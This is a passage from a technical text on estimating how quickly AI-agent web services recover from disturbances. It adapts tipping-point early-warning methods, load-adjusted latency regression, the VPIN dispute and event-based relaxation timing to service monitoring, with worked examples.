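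The choice of detrending method affects the ratio of the two spectra less than it affects autocorrelation. Subtracting the same kind of moving average from both series multiplies both spectra by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. But if the subtraction removes almost all slow fluctuations, little is left for calculating the ratio at low frequencies.

Clarke and colleagues tested ROSA on the simulation in which very persistent noise had hidden an approaching tipping point. The estimated λ fell towards zero and stayed close to its true value. In another simulation, λ was constant but the noise became more persistent. Variance and autocorrelation rose, giving a false alarm, but ROSA's estimate of λ showed no overall trend.

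They then looked at simulated dieback of the Amazon rainforest in five climate models, where carbon dioxide increased by 1% a year. At each location where vegetation collapsed abruptly, they compared monthly vegetation carbon with air temperature, which they used as the disturbance. They counted a detection if an indicator had risen consistently enough over the 20 years before the collapse. ROSA detected more collapses than autocorrelation in each model, and often more than variance. But the comparison included only places where a collapse occurred, so it didn't measure false alarms, and an indicator that rose everywhere would have scored perfectly.

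Morr and Boers criticise ROSA for using a formula for continuous time. Real readings come at intervals, so the formula can cause considerable bias at the highest frequencies the readings can capture. Leaving these frequencies out of the fit loses little information about λ.

### The delay after a regular load cycle

Some agents run on a schedule, for example at the start of every minute. Such a cycle is a nuisance for methods based on random fluctuations, but it is also a repeated, predictable disturbance. Williamson, Bathiany and Lenton (2016), in *Early warning signals of tipping points in periodically forced systems*, use the response to it as a measure of recovery. If demand follows a sine wave with angular frequency ω, the response follows the same wave with a delay. In the notation of the linear recovery model,

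phase lag = arctan(ω/λ)

delay in seconds = arctan(ω/λ)/ω

size of response/size of load cycle = 1/√(λ² + ω²)

Suppose load rises and falls every 60 seconds, so that ω is 0.105 per second. If λ is 0.069 per second, latency peaks about 9.4 seconds after load does. If λ falls to 0.028 per second, the lag grows to about 12.5 seconds. The relaxation time rises from 14 to 36 seconds, but the latency swings grow by only 16%.

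The delay is also more reliable than the size of the swings, which depends on how much the load varies. In satellite records of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2015, Williamson and colleagues found that the yearly swing in ice area grew by about 11%, but its delay behind sunlight hardly changed. They concluded that recovery had probably not slowed and that the larger swing could have other causes, such as changes in clouds or air temperature. They also warned that in simple models of sea ice, recovery slows only very close to the tipping point.

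The method is most useful when the load cycle and the relaxation time are of similar length. If the relaxation time is much longer than the cycle, the delay is close to a quarter of the cycle, or 15 seconds in this example, and hardly depends on λ. If the true delay is 12.5 seconds, measuring it wrong by up to one second can put the estimated relaxation time anywhere from 25 to 60 seconds. If the cycle is much longer than the relaxation time, the delay roughly equals the relaxation time but is hard to measure. For a service with a relaxation time of five minutes, latency peaks about five minutes after daily demand does, but near the peak of a smooth daily cycle, latency changes in five minutes by only about 0.02% of the cycle's amplitude.

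Scheduled agents cause sharp spikes rather than a smooth wave. Williamson and colleagues show that the method works for any regular pattern, because a Fourier transform can split the pattern into separate waves. These have periods of 60, 30, 20 seconds and so on, and each has its own delay. For the 30-second wave, the delay would grow from 6.0 to 6.9 seconds in the same example. If the delays of different waves give different values of λ, the linear recovery model does not fit the service.

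Logging can distort the delay too. If a service records each latency when the request finishes, a request that took 10 seconds appears in the log 10 seconds after it arrived. The measured delay then includes the latency itself and grows when the service becomes slower, even if recovery has not changed. Operators should assign each latency to the time the request arrived.

### When the demand record is misleading

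Offered load excludes retries, but a request log may include them. Suppose latency would recover at 0.2 per minute without retries, but each extra second of latency leads to retries that push latency up by 0.1 seconds per minute. The true recovery rate is then

λ = 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 per minute

and the relaxation time is 10 minutes. If an operator applies ROSA to total traffic, retries count as an outside disturbance, and the method returns 0.2 per minute. It would miss a loss of half the recovery rate. Applied to first attempts only, it returns the correct value of 0.1. The difference between the two estimates measures how much the retries slow recovery.

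This separation requires detailed records. *SMetric* (2026) describes request logs from two clusters that serve a commercial coding agent. The logs record whether a person or an agent triggered each request, and which earlier request it followed. The requests carried no session identifiers, so the researchers had to reconstruct the links afterwards. An operator that serves other companies' agents may not be able to reconstruct them all.

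The operator may also log demand in the wrong units. Clarke and colleagues warn that if an analyst chooses the wrong disturbance, changes in that variable can look like changes in λ. Nixon and colleagues found that similar numbers of requests can represent different amounts of work, and that over the year inputs became longer and outputs shorter. As agents send longer documents, each request has a larger effect on latency. If the operator measures demand by counting requests, then with g fixed, the ratio rises at all frequencies and λ appears to fall. Measuring demand in tokens reduces this error.

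Errors in measured latency also bias the estimate. They add about the same power at every frequency, so they distort the ratio most where its true value is small. In the example with λ = 0.2 per minute, an error that adds 0.6 to the ratio raises it by 3% at a period of two hours but nearly doubles it at five minutes. If the operator also fits g, the flatter curve makes recovery look faster than it is. This bias shrinks as traffic grows, as it does in the regression with a moving baseline. Unlogged disturbances, such as deployments, have similar effects. Engineers reduce this bias by using the cross-spectrum of demand and latency, which keeps only the part of latency that varies consistently with demand.

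The problem is more fundamental if recovery depends on a system's history as well as its current state. Khalighi, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Memory reshapes stability landscapes*, added such memory to 1,000 randomly generated models with two stable states. Memory consistently slowed recovery, but it also tended to increase the disturbance needed to push the system into the other state, so slower recovery did not mean that collapse was closer. When they fitted a model without memory to data from a system with memory, the model could reproduce the observed behaviour but put the tipping points in the wrong places.

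Agent services may have this kind of memory, for example because agents record failed calls and avoid a tool long after it starts working again. In Khalighi and colleagues' simulations, memory made readings more erratic from moment to moment but more persistent when averaged over short windows. Relaxation times estimated from readings at different intervals may therefore disagree, as they did in the road-icing study.

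### Changes in the data and the odds of a false alarm

Even if the pattern of demand stays the same, the way an operator collects data can change. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) describes several such changes that produce false trends in climate records. Most of them probably have a counterpart in an agent service.

| Change in the data | Effect on the proxies | Possible counterpart in an agent service |
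|---|---|---|
| Interpolation between a growing number of readings | Variance rises, autocorrelation falls | More frequent logging of a metric that used to have gaps |
| Averaging over a growing number of series | Autocorrelation rises, variance falls | New regions join a global average |
| Recording a rising quantity only above a threshold | Both rise | A count of requests that exceed a latency limit |
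| One large event within the period | Both can rise | A major outage |

In the first two cases, the proxies move in opposite directions, so an analyst who requires both to rise avoids a false alarm, but this doesn't help in the other two. In a climate simulation of the years 1120 to 1270, which included a huge volcanic eruption in 1257, autocorrelation rose significantly over 20% of the Earth's surface and variance over 24%. Rietkerk and colleagues found that even these areas were not significant overall, because neighbouring places vary together. An operator who monitors 100 services should likewise expect several to show a statistically significant trend by chance. If the services share a model provider, many may show one at the same time.

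Recovery can also slow without a tipping point ahead. In a simple model of Atlantic Ocean circulation, Rietkerk and colleagues found that variance and autocorrelation rose before both an abrupt collapse and a smooth, reversible change. Before a smooth change, an operator would be wrong to predict a sudden failure, but recovery has still slowed and users still wait longer after each disturbance.

With so many possible explanations, the probability that an alarm is correct depends on how common each one is. Rietkerk and colleagues recommend Bayes' rule:

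odds after the signal = odds before the signal × (probability of the signal if the hypothesis is true/probability of the signal if it is false)

In their hypothetical example, a moderate upward trend is about five times as likely without an approaching tipping point as with one. If the odds of a tipping point were 1 to 2 beforehand, the trend lowers them to about 0.1 to 1, a probability of 8.7%. Yet the trend is statistically significant when compared with random fluctuations alone, and a careless analyst might conclude that a tipping point is more than 95% likely.

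The same rule shows how much a record of demand helps. Suppose a service loses recovery in one week out of 50. An alarm goes off in 80% of those weeks, but also in 20% of the others, mostly because demand has become burstier or more persistent. An alarm then has only about an 8% chance of indicating a real loss of recovery. If the operator uses recorded demand to rule out nine out of ten false alarms without missing more real losses, that chance rises to about 45%.

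## Adjusting a metric for load

Latency, error counts and message rates depend on both the level of demand and its fluctuations. An operator can adjust for load by dividing a metric by load, by predicting the metric from load and studying the prediction error, or by comparing only periods of equal load. All three methods can mislead if the measured load partly depends on the service's own condition.

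### Dividing by load

Dividing a metric by load works when the metric grows in proportion to load. If 1,000 requests produce 10 errors and 10,000 produce 100, the error rate is 1% in both cases. But if a scheduled job causes five errors a minute regardless of how many requests users send, the error rate is 1% at night, with 500 requests a minute, and 0.1% by day, with 5,000, so the service seems to improve every morning. Division is even less suitable for latency. In the single-server queue, latency rises from 20 to 200 ms when arrivals rise from 50 to 95 a second, so latency divided by arrivals still rises more than fivefold.

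Even a suitable ratio fluctuates less as traffic grows. If each request fails independently with probability p, the standard error of the error rate over N requests is √(p(1 − p)/N). At a true error rate of 1%, this is 0.31 percentage points with 1,000 requests and 0.10 with 10,000. The tenfold growth in traffic therefore cuts the sampling variance to a tenth, which could look like faster recovery.

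Autocorrelation moves the other way, because there is less random error to hide the real fluctuations. Suppose the true failure probability fluctuates around 1% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points and a relaxation time of 5 minutes, and the operator calculates the error rate once a minute.

| Requests per minute | Standard deviation of measured error rate | Measured AC1 |
|---|---|---|
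| 1,000 | 0.33 points | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 points | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 points | 0.75 |

The true AC1 is 0.82 in every row. If failures are independent, the operator can correct both figures by subtracting p(1 − p)/N from the measured variance. A fault that makes many requests fail together adds more scatter than this correction removes.

Another remedy is to end each window after a fixed number of requests, which keeps the random error constant. But the windows then get shorter in busy periods. With a relaxation time of 5 minutes, the true failure probabilities in neighbouring windows have a correlation of 0.82 for one-minute windows and 0.98 for six-second windows. The operator therefore has to use the actual window lengths to convert these correlations into relaxation times.

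Retries also distort the ratio. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks fail, and agents retry each of them three times without success. The service then receives 1,300 attempts, of which 400 fail, so the failure share is 10% of tasks but 31% of attempts. If the agents' developers reduce retries to one, the share of failed attempts drops to 18%, although the same 100 tasks still fail. If every first retry succeeds, 9% of attempts fail but no task does. An operator should count failed tasks to estimate how many users the failures affect, and use the share of failed attempts to see how much capacity they waste.

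### When one request is not one unit of load

Agents' requests vary so much in size that the number of requests is a poor measure of load. *GAUSS* (Bharadwaj, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), a simulator for language-model services, describes each request by how many tokens are in its input, how many of those are already cached, and how many are in its output. The server reads the uncached part of the input in chunks. Each chunk takes a fixed time plus a time proportional to all the text up to that point, so the total reading time grows faster than the length of the text.

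Suppose a model processes its input in chunks of 1,000 tokens, and each chunk takes 20 ms plus 1 ms for every 1,000 tokens of text up to the chunk's end. A short query of 1,000 tokens takes 21 ms. A new document of 50,000 tokens takes 2,275 ms, about 108 times as long. A 50,000-token input with 49,000 tokens already in the cache takes only 70 ms, which can happen when an agent resends a long conversation with one new tool result. Counting requests treats all three inputs as equal, and counting input tokens treats the last two as equal.

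Even the total amount of work is not enough. For a single server with random arrivals that processes requests in order, Bharadwaj and colleagues use a standard result:

mean wait = a × mean of S²/(2(1 − ρ))

Here S is the processing time of a request. The formula squares S, so a few long requests can greatly increase the mean wait. Suppose 8 requests arrive each second and each takes 100 ms. Then ρ is 0.8 and the mean wait is 0.2 seconds. Now suppose 1% of requests take 5 seconds and the rest take about 50 ms. The arrival rate and utilisation are unchanged, but the mean wait rises to about 5 seconds. An operator who adjusts only for those two would conclude that the service has a fault, when in fact a few agents have started sending long tasks.

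The mix may be stable enough to measure only once. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that it hardly changed from day to day during busy periods, because most requests shared a long, cached set of instructions. The mix may be less stable in a service that many parties use for different purposes. Xiang and colleagues analyse ordinary language, multimodal and reasoning workloads separately, and a single agent task can involve all three.

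### Predicting the metric from the workload

Kelly (2005), in *Detecting Performance Anomalies in Global Applications*, asked whether a system's workload accounts for its performance. If it does, the remedy may be more capacity. If it does not, engineers should look for a fault. The method needs only a log with the type and response time of each transaction. For each five-minute interval, it models the sum of all response times as

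y = α₁N₁ + α₂N₂ + …

where N₁ is the number of transactions of the first type and α₁ is the typical time one of them takes. There is no constant term, because an interval without transactions has no response time. Regression finds the values of α that make the total error smallest. Kelly's preferred version minimises the sum of absolute errors, so that a few extreme intervals cannot dominate the fit.

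Suppose an agent service handles short queries that take 2 seconds, tool choices that take 1 second and long tasks that take 60 seconds. An interval with 1,000 short queries, 500 tool choices and 10 long tasks should take 3,100 seconds in total. If long tasks replace 40 of the short queries, the expected total rises to 5,420 seconds. Average latency rises from 2.1 to 3.6 seconds with the same number of requests, and the change in mix explains the whole rise. If the total were 5,420 seconds with the original mix, 2,320 seconds would be unexplained.

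Kelly tested the method on three commercial systems.

| System | Duration | Transactions | Types | Total absolute error/total response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop | 4.6 days | 159,247 | 93 | 20% |
| Global business application "FT" | 31.7 days | 5,943,847 | 96 | 18% |
| Global business application "VDR" | 10.0 days | 466,729 | 37 | 15% |

For FT, the model was within 10% of the true value about half of the time and almost never wrong by more than a factor of two. FT also had a known fault. Its limit on database connections was too low, so requests queued for connections when traffic was heavy. The operators recalled three episodes and roughly when they happened. Response times in one episode were far above the model's values, but most points from the other two were close to them. Kelly thinks these two were probably not real occurrences of the fault, because their average response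 times were much lower. False alarms were very rare, but the evidence that the method detects faults comes from only one episode.

The model also assumes that requests spend most of their time being processed, not waiting. Kelly expects it to lose accuracy even under moderately heavy load, because waiting times do not add up by transaction type. The model therefore works best where load has little effect on recovery.

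Cherkasova and colleagues (2008) also used regression on transaction types, to distinguish anomalies from changes in the application or the workload. In the example above, a larger share of long tasks is a change in the workload, and the old values of α still fit. A software release that makes every tool choice take 1.5 seconds instead of 1 is a change in the application. The old values stop fitting, but a new set fits all the data after the release. If no set of values fits for long, the cause is probably a fault. The distinction matters for measuring recovery because a release can permanently raise latency without making disturbances fade more slowly.

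Mukherjee, Baluta and colleagues, in *RAD*, a method for web services in the cloud, include waiting time. They send the service a small stream of test requests and predict how long these should take. For each resource, such as a processor or a disk, the predicted time is

D/(1 − U)

where D is the time the request needs from an idle resource and U is the fraction of time the resource is busy. If D is 50 ms, the prediction is 100 ms at U = 0.5 and 250 ms at U = 0.8. If the test requests take 250 ms when U is only 0.5, competition for hardware does not explain the delay, and the cause may be a software limit, such as too few threads, or another customer's program on the same machine. The method raises an alarm if the measured average is above the prediction and the difference is statistically significant.

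But U measures how busy the hardware is, regardless of the cause. Suppose a runaway clean-up program raises U from 0.4 to 0.8 while users send the same requests as before. The predicted time rises from 83 to 250 ms and the measured time rises with it, so comparing them doesn't reveal the fault. The operator therefore also needs a prediction based on offered load. The difference between the two predictions shows how much of the delay comes from extra work on the machines.

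Language-model services need a latency prediction for each request or batch because normal latencies vary widely. Du, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out that a low fixed threshold sets off false alarms for long texts, while a high one misses slowdowns in short requests. Their monitoring system, *LatencyPrism*, built at Alibaba Cloud, compares the time each step of the model takes with the time expected for the current workload. It has run on thousands of processors for over six months, and its permanent monitoring adds less than 0.5% to their workload. The developers report their own F1 score of 0.98 for telling faults from the effects of workload. This score combines the share of faults detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The share of correct alarms falls when faults are rarer than in the test data.

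The system separates the time a model takes to run from the time a request waits in the queue, which helps engineers find a processor slowed by overheating. But a backlog that clears too slowly shows up mainly in the waiting time, so an operator who wants to measure recovery has to analyse that too.

Regression can also miss a loss of recovery because a model that learns from recent data adapts to gradual decline. Kelly suggests refitting the model after every interval, for example on the previous week or month. If latency at a given load rises by 2% a week, it never exceeds the prediction of a model fitted to the latest week by much more than 2%, although it is 67% higher after half a year. A second model fitted to a period when the service was known to be healthy avoids this problem, but it becomes unreliable when the software or hardware changes.

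The other weakness is that subtracting the predicted average latency removes only the effect of load on the average. Even if the prediction is perfect at every load, the remainder will fluctuate more widely and more slowly in busy hours, as the single-server queue does at high utilisation. A busier month can therefore raise the variance and autocorrelation of the remainder even if the system has no fault.

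### Comparing periods of equal load

Matching avoids this problem by comparing fluctuations only with others at the same load. It also needs no assumption about the shape of the curve. An operator could compare this week's latency at 78 to 82 requests a second with last month's latency at the same rate. Mukherjee and colleagues use matching to find the cause of an alarm. They look up earlier fault-free intervals with the same mix of requests, then check which program or type of request now behaves differently.

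At high utilisation, the periods being compared have to match very closely in load. For the server with a capacity of 100 requests a second, the relaxation time is 0.11 seconds at 49 arrivals a second and 0.12 at 51, but it is 10.8 seconds at 94 and 24.5 at 96. At high load, a difference of two requests a second can therefore more than double the relaxation time, which is as large as the effect of many faults.

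Matching closely on load leaves few intervals to compare. A month contains 8,640 five-minute intervals. If an operator divides the request rate, the average input length and the average output length into ten levels each, there are 1,000 combinations, with fewer than nine intervals each on average. Many will have none. A growing service also reaches new loads, which have no earlier match. Regression can extend the curve to those loads only by assuming that its shape continues, and the curve is steepest there.

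The load in the preceding minutes matters too. A server receiving 80 requests a second has a short queue on the way up to the morning peak, but just after the peak it may still be working through a backlog at that same load. Matched periods should therefore have had similar loads for at least several relaxation times beforehand.

### When load responds to performance

All of these adjustments treat load as a cause of slow performance. But agents that wait for an answer before sending their next request send fewer requests when the service is slow. Suppose 600 agents each wait for an answer, run a tool for 8 seconds and then send another request. If latency is R seconds,

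requests per second = 600/(8 + R)

With a latency of 2 seconds, the agents send 60 requests a second. Then a fault reduces the service's capacity from 75 requests a second to 20. The queue grows until most agents are waiting, latency settles at 22 seconds, and traffic falls to 20 requests a second. If the senders instead kept sending 60 requests a second however long the delay, the queue would grow by 40 requests every second. After ten minutes, a new request would have to wait 20 minutes.

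Latency therefore rises less when agents wait for answers before sending more requests, but part of the damage is hidden in a lower request rate. An operator who compares this period with quiet nights at 20 requests a second would still notice the 22-second latency. But the comparison would not show that the agents' work has also fallen by two-thirds, because it treats the low traffic as given.

Adjusting for some measures of load hides the fault completely. In this example, the number of requests in progress rises from 120 to 440. Average latency equals the average number in progress divided by the number completed per second, which here is 440/20, or 22 seconds. A regression that includes both quantities can therefore explain latency whatever its cause, leaving no residual. Adjusting for total traffic, including retries, can hide a fault in a similar way.

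The loss is hardest to see when agents stay away after a fault. Suppose users normally start 600 tasks a minute and each task needs one request. During an outage, the agents stop calling the service, and after the repair they return gradually, with a relaxation time of 30 minutes. Ten minutes after the repair, the service receives only 170 requests a minute. It answers them all without error, and faster than usual because it has spare capacity, but the latency is normal for that load. Every adjusted metric suggests full recovery, although the ecosystem is doing 28% of its usual work. The adjustment hides the slow recovery because it removes the effect of traffic, and the slow return of traffic is the slow recovery.

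The cache causes a similar problem. It is empty after a restart, so the request that took 70 ms to read in the earlier example takes 2,275 ms. A model that includes the number of cached tokens predicts this increase, so the adjusted metric shows nothing unusual. That is useful for finding a faulty processor. But if the cache now takes an hour to refill instead of ten minutes, recovery has slowed, and the adjusted metric doesn't show it.

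An operator should adjust the metric using a measure of load that the service's performance cannot change, at least over the time of interest. The number of tasks that users and schedules start is better than the number of requests, because most agents wait for each answer before continuing a task, so a slow service receives fewer requests. Even the number of tasks becomes less reliable in long outages, because users may give up after a while, though scheduled tasks may keep starting on time. The operator could instead use the usual demand for that time of the week, which the outage does not affect, but this misses real changes in demand.

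Test requests provide another check. Mukherjee and colleagues send theirs at random intervals, averaging two connections a second. The rate does not depend on how slowly the service responds, so the requests sample bad periods as often as good ones. In their setup, this added at most 2 to 3% to response times. Test requests show how the service handles a typical request, but not whether the agents have come back.

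### A warning from financial markets

The dispute over VPIN, the "volume-synchronized probability of informed trading", shows how an adjustment for load can reintroduce the effect of load. VPIN is meant to measure how one-sided trading is, because one-sided orders may come from traders who know more than others. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara reported in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* (2010) that it captured a growing danger in the hours and days before the crash of 6 May 2010, the same crash in which Filimonov and Sornette found a high branching ratio. In *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (2012), they presented a revised version as a useful indicator of short-term volatility.

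VPIN advances with trading volume instead of clock time. In the version that Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, examined first, each "bucket" contains 40,000 contracts, about a fiftieth of an average day's volume. The calculation divides the trades in a bucket into one-minute bars and counts a whole bar as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell. The imbalance of the bucket is

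|contracts bought − contracts sold|/total contracts

and VPIN is the average over the last 50 buckets. Because every bucket has the same volume, VPIN seems to be free of the effect of volume.

But each bar still covers one minute, however fast trading is. When trading speeds up, fewer bars fill a bucket, so buying and selling tend to cancel out less. Suppose each bar has the same volume and a coin toss decides whether it counts as buying or selling. Andersen and Bondarenko show that the expected imbalance is 0.25 with ten bars in a bucket, 0.5 with two and 1 with one. They also take a fixed sequence of trades and change only its speed. The imbalance is 0 at the original speed, 0.4 at twice the speed, 0.6 at four times and 1 at six times.

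They then analysed trades in the S&P 500 futures contract from January 2008 to July 2010. The coin-toss version, which uses the number of bars but ignores prices, had a correlation of 0.77 with the real VPIN. When they replaced the one-minute bars with blocks of 1,000 contracts, VPIN's correlation with daily volume fell from 0.62 to −0.09. VPIN explained 2.4% of the variation in the size of price changes over the next bucket, the coin-toss version 7.6% and the previous day's trading volume 8.9%. After they controlled for volume, higher VPIN was associated with slightly smaller price changes. VPIN was high just before the crash, but it had been higher on 26 earlier days and reached its record only after the crash.

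In a rejoinder also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara reject these findings. They say that their critics "attack a methodology we do not advocate" and that independent research supports VPIN. According to Andersen and Bondarenko's *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), Easley and his coauthors also argue that VPIN stayed above its 99% level for more than an hour before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko calculate that the original version had exceeded only its 95.3% level for an hour, and that it had done so for at least an hour on 39 earlier days.

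An independent study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried 16,000 combinations of settings for VPIN. With suitable settings, volatility was above average after 93% of extreme VPIN readings. Andersen and Bondarenko reply that volatility is persistent, so almost any measure related to it would do well on this test. When they used current volatility as the signal, volatility on the S&P 500 contract was above average after every reading in the top 5%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the laboratory averaged its results over many contracts, some of which may be harder to predict. But it shows that a 93% success rate means little without a simple measure to compare it with.

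The effect of the one-minute bars follows from arithmetic and does not depend on whose data are used. The forecasting results are less general. They come from one contract and one side of the dispute, and later versions of VPIN use different bars and classify trades differently. Andersen and Bondarenko also concede that trading may speed up because orders have become one-sided. Controlling for volume could then remove part of what VPIN is supposed to detect. Their results therefore show that VPIN added little information beyond volume, but they do not show that one-sided trading is harmless. The same uncertainty arises when agents respond to a slow service.

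An operator of an agent service could easily build a metric with the same flaw. Suppose the operator calculates the imbalance between slow and fast traffic for every 10,000 requests, using logs that label each whole minute as slow or fast. Each value combines ten minutes at 1,000 requests a minute, but only two at 5,000. If the labels were random, the average imbalance would double from 0.25 to 0.5 just because traffic grew.

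The operator can check for this with a version of the coin-toss test. They keep the traffic in each minute but assign the labels "slow" and "fast" at random, then recalculate the metric. If the random version rises and falls with the real one, the metric mostly follows traffic. The operator should also check whether the adjusted metric predicts later failures better than traffic alone, using failures that were not used to design the metric.

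### An adjusted level is still a level

Even a perfect adjustment shows only how far a metric is from its expected value, not how fast it returns to it. In the earlier example of a service whose hourly deployments each add 8 seconds of latency, average latency rose by 0.67 seconds. Load adjustment cannot show whether normal latency rose by that amount or the recovery rate fell from 0.2 to 0.1 per minute.

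Following the excess over the old normal latency after each deployment separates the two explanations:

| Time since deployment | Normal latency has risen | Recovery rate has halved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.6 s | 4.9 s |
| 15 minutes | 1.1 s | 1.8 s |
| 50 minutes | 0.7 s | 0.1 s |

If normal latency has risen, the excess falls quickly but levels off at about 0.7 seconds. If recovery has slowed, the excess falls more slowly but almost disappears.

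Load adjustment makes recovery timing more accurate when load changes during the recovery. If a deployment at 08:00 raises latency, and growing traffic lifts normal latency from 2 to 3 seconds by 09:00, latency never returns to 2 seconds. An operator waiting for that value would conclude that the service has not recovered. Subtracting the latency expected at each moment's load leaves only the deviation caused by the deployment. The operator can then measure how fast that deviation decays and compare it with the usual recovery at a similar load.

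## Measuring relaxation after routine incidents

The most direct way to find a service's recovery rate λ is to time its return to normal after a known disturbance. Such disturbances are common in agent services and include deployments, failovers and brief rate limiting by an operator. Variance and autocorrelation depend on the properties of the noise, whereas the excess latency after a deployment is often much larger than the noise. However, each event gives only one rough estimate of λ, and the events differ from one another.

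### From one event to a recovery rate

An operator can measure recovery in six steps:

1. Choose a kind of event that happens regularly and leaves its start and end in a log, such as a weekly failover.
2. Estimate what latency would have been without the event, from detrended data or from event-free hours with the same load.
3. Subtract this baseline from the measured latency to get the excess latency.
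4. Fit the curve A exp(−λt) to the excess latency, with t = 0 at the moment the disturbance ends.
5. Record the size of the disturbance, A, and the load along with λ.
6. Compare events of similar size and load from different months.

Suppose a failover leaves latency 400 ms above its baseline, and 30 seconds later the excess is 50 ms. Then

λ = ln(400/50)/30 = 0.069 per second

and the relaxation time is 14 seconds. Some months later, another failover at the same load again raises latency by 400 ms, but the excess takes 75 seconds to fall to 50 ms. Now

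λ = ln(400/50)/75 = 0.028 per second

and the relaxation time is 36 seconds. If the service still has the same nominal capacity, the difference points to a loss of recovery.

Two readings are enough to calculate λ but not to estimate it reliably. If latency fluctuates by 20 ms from one reading to the next, the last reading could as easily have been 30 or 70 ms, giving a λ of 0.086 or 0.058. Fitting a curve to all the readings averages out much of this error. Fitting the curve to the excess itself is better than fitting a straight line to its logarithm, because the logarithm magnifies the noise in small values and is undefined for negative ones.

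An error in the baseline matters most late in the recovery, when the excess is small. If the estimated baseline is 30 ms too low, the excess seems to fall from 430 to 80 ms, and the relaxation time comes out as 18 seconds instead of 14. The operator can avoid this by fitting the final level together with A and λ, provided the readings continue for several relaxation times after the event. This is necessary after a deployment anyway, because new software often has a different normal latency.

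The readings also have to be frequent. A dashboard that stores one value a minute would reduce the 30-second recovery to a single point. Operators who delete detailed logs after a few days should therefore keep the logs from the minutes around each event.

It can be hard to say when a disturbance ends. In a deployment that restarts servers one after another for ten minutes, recovery from the first restart overlaps with the later ones, so t = 0 is the moment when the last server is back. Lifting a rate limit can itself disturb the service, because the agents it refused may all return at once. A failover may move traffic to machines with empty caches, in which case the measured recovery includes the time the caches take to fill. Events of the same kind can still be compared, but these effects are a reason not to compare a failover in March with a deployment in September.

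### Recoveries that are not exponential

The recovery in the example above is exponential, so the excess halves every 10 seconds. The table compares it with two other recoveries that also begin at 400 ms and reach 50 ms after 30 seconds.

| Shape of recovery | Time to 200 ms | Time to 100 ms | Time to 50 ms | Time to 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s | 53 s |
| Constant rate | 17 s | 26 s | 30 s | 33 s |
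| Fast, then slow | 5 s | 12 s | 30 s | 98 s |

A large queue backlog drains at a nearly constant rate. The last row could describe a service whose queue clears quickly but whose cache takes longer to refill. An operator who records only the time to reach 50 ms would consider all three recoveries equal.

Another method, which works for a recovery of any shape, is to add up the excess from start to finish and divide by the initial excess. This gives 14 seconds for the exponential decay, which is its relaxation time, and 17 seconds for the recovery at a constant rate. It also gives 14 seconds for the recovery with the slow tail, even though that recovery takes almost twice as long as the exponential one to get within 10 ms of normal, so the successive halving times are worth recording too.

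The shape of the recovery curve is also why it helps to compare events of similar size. If the excess drains at a constant rate, a disturbance of 800 ms takes 64 seconds to fall to 50 ms. The exponential formula then gives λ = 0.043 instead of 0.069, which is 38% lower even though the service has not changed. Larger deployments alone could therefore produce a downward trend in λ.

### How many events an operator needs

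Recovery rates vary from event to event even in a stable service. They vary by factors, so their logarithms are easier to work with. Suppose the natural logarithm of λ has a standard deviation of 0.8, so that a typical event recovers between 0.45 and 2.2 times as fast as the median. Two events from the same unchanged service would then differ by a factor of at least 2.5 about 42% of the time. The two failovers above differ by that much, which is therefore little evidence that the service's recovery has changed.

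The number of events needed in each period follows from the usual formula for comparing two averages:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s²/(ln r)²

Here s is the standard deviation of ln λ and r is the factor by which λ changes. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real change. For s = 0.8 and a halving of λ,

n = 2 × 7.85 × 0.64/0.48 ≈ 21

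| Fall in λ | s = 0.4 | s = 0.8 | s = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 21 | 52 |
| 25% | 31 | 122 | 297 |
| 10% | 227 | 906 | 2,210 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of events needed when samples are very small. With a weekly failover, 21 events take almost five months, and the operator needs a second period of the same length for comparison. A service with two similar deployments a day needs 11 days for each period. Most operators can't detect small losses of recovery, since at s = 0.8 even a service with two deployments a day would need well over a year per period to detect a fall of 10%.

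Even samples of 21 events give only a rough estimate of how much recovery has changed. If the typical λ falls by half between two such samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 19% fall to a 69% fall.

Reducing the scatter s in ln λ helps more than waiting for more events, because the number of events needed per period, n, grows with the square of s. Some of the scatter comes from differences in load and event size, and regressing ln λ on both can remove that part. If the regression explains half the variance, 11 events per period are enough instead of 21.

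Events that happen close together provide less information than independent ones. Three deployments on one day share the same software, the same mix of tasks and perhaps the same fault at a supplier. If their recovery rates have a correlation of 0.5, the operator needs twice as many events as if they were independent. Repeated checks also add false alarms. An operator who runs a comparison every month at the 5% level has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the comparisons are independent.

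### Which events enter the comparison

Recovery measurements based on the incident lists that most companies already keep can be biased. Software or staff usually add an event to the list because of its effects, and those effects depend on how fast the service recovers.

Suppose an alerting program opens an incident when latency stays more than 50 ms above its baseline for a full minute. In one month, 99 disturbances add 300 ms each and one adds 5 seconds. At λ = 0.069, the small disturbances fade to 50 ms within 26 seconds, so the incident log contains only the large one, which lasts 66 seconds. If λ falls to 0.028, recovery takes 2.5 times as long. The small disturbances then last 65 seconds and the large one 166, so the log contains all 100, but their average duration is still 66 seconds. The number of incidents does rise, but an increase in disturbances could also cause that.

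The criteria for recording an incident can change as well. Datadog's *What Is MTTR?* warns that teams with better detection start to catch smaller incidents, which can raise or lower the average duration even if the response hasn't changed. An operator should therefore choose events by their cause from the deployment and failover log, including those nobody noticed.

Overlapping events cause a related problem by making recovery look slower than it is. Suppose a second, unnoticed disturbance adds 100 ms in the middle of the 30-second recovery. The excess at the end is then 85 ms instead of 50, and the estimated λ falls from 0.069 to 0.051. If the operator knows about the second event and the linear recovery model holds, they can correct the estimate by fitting two decays with the same λ and different starting times.

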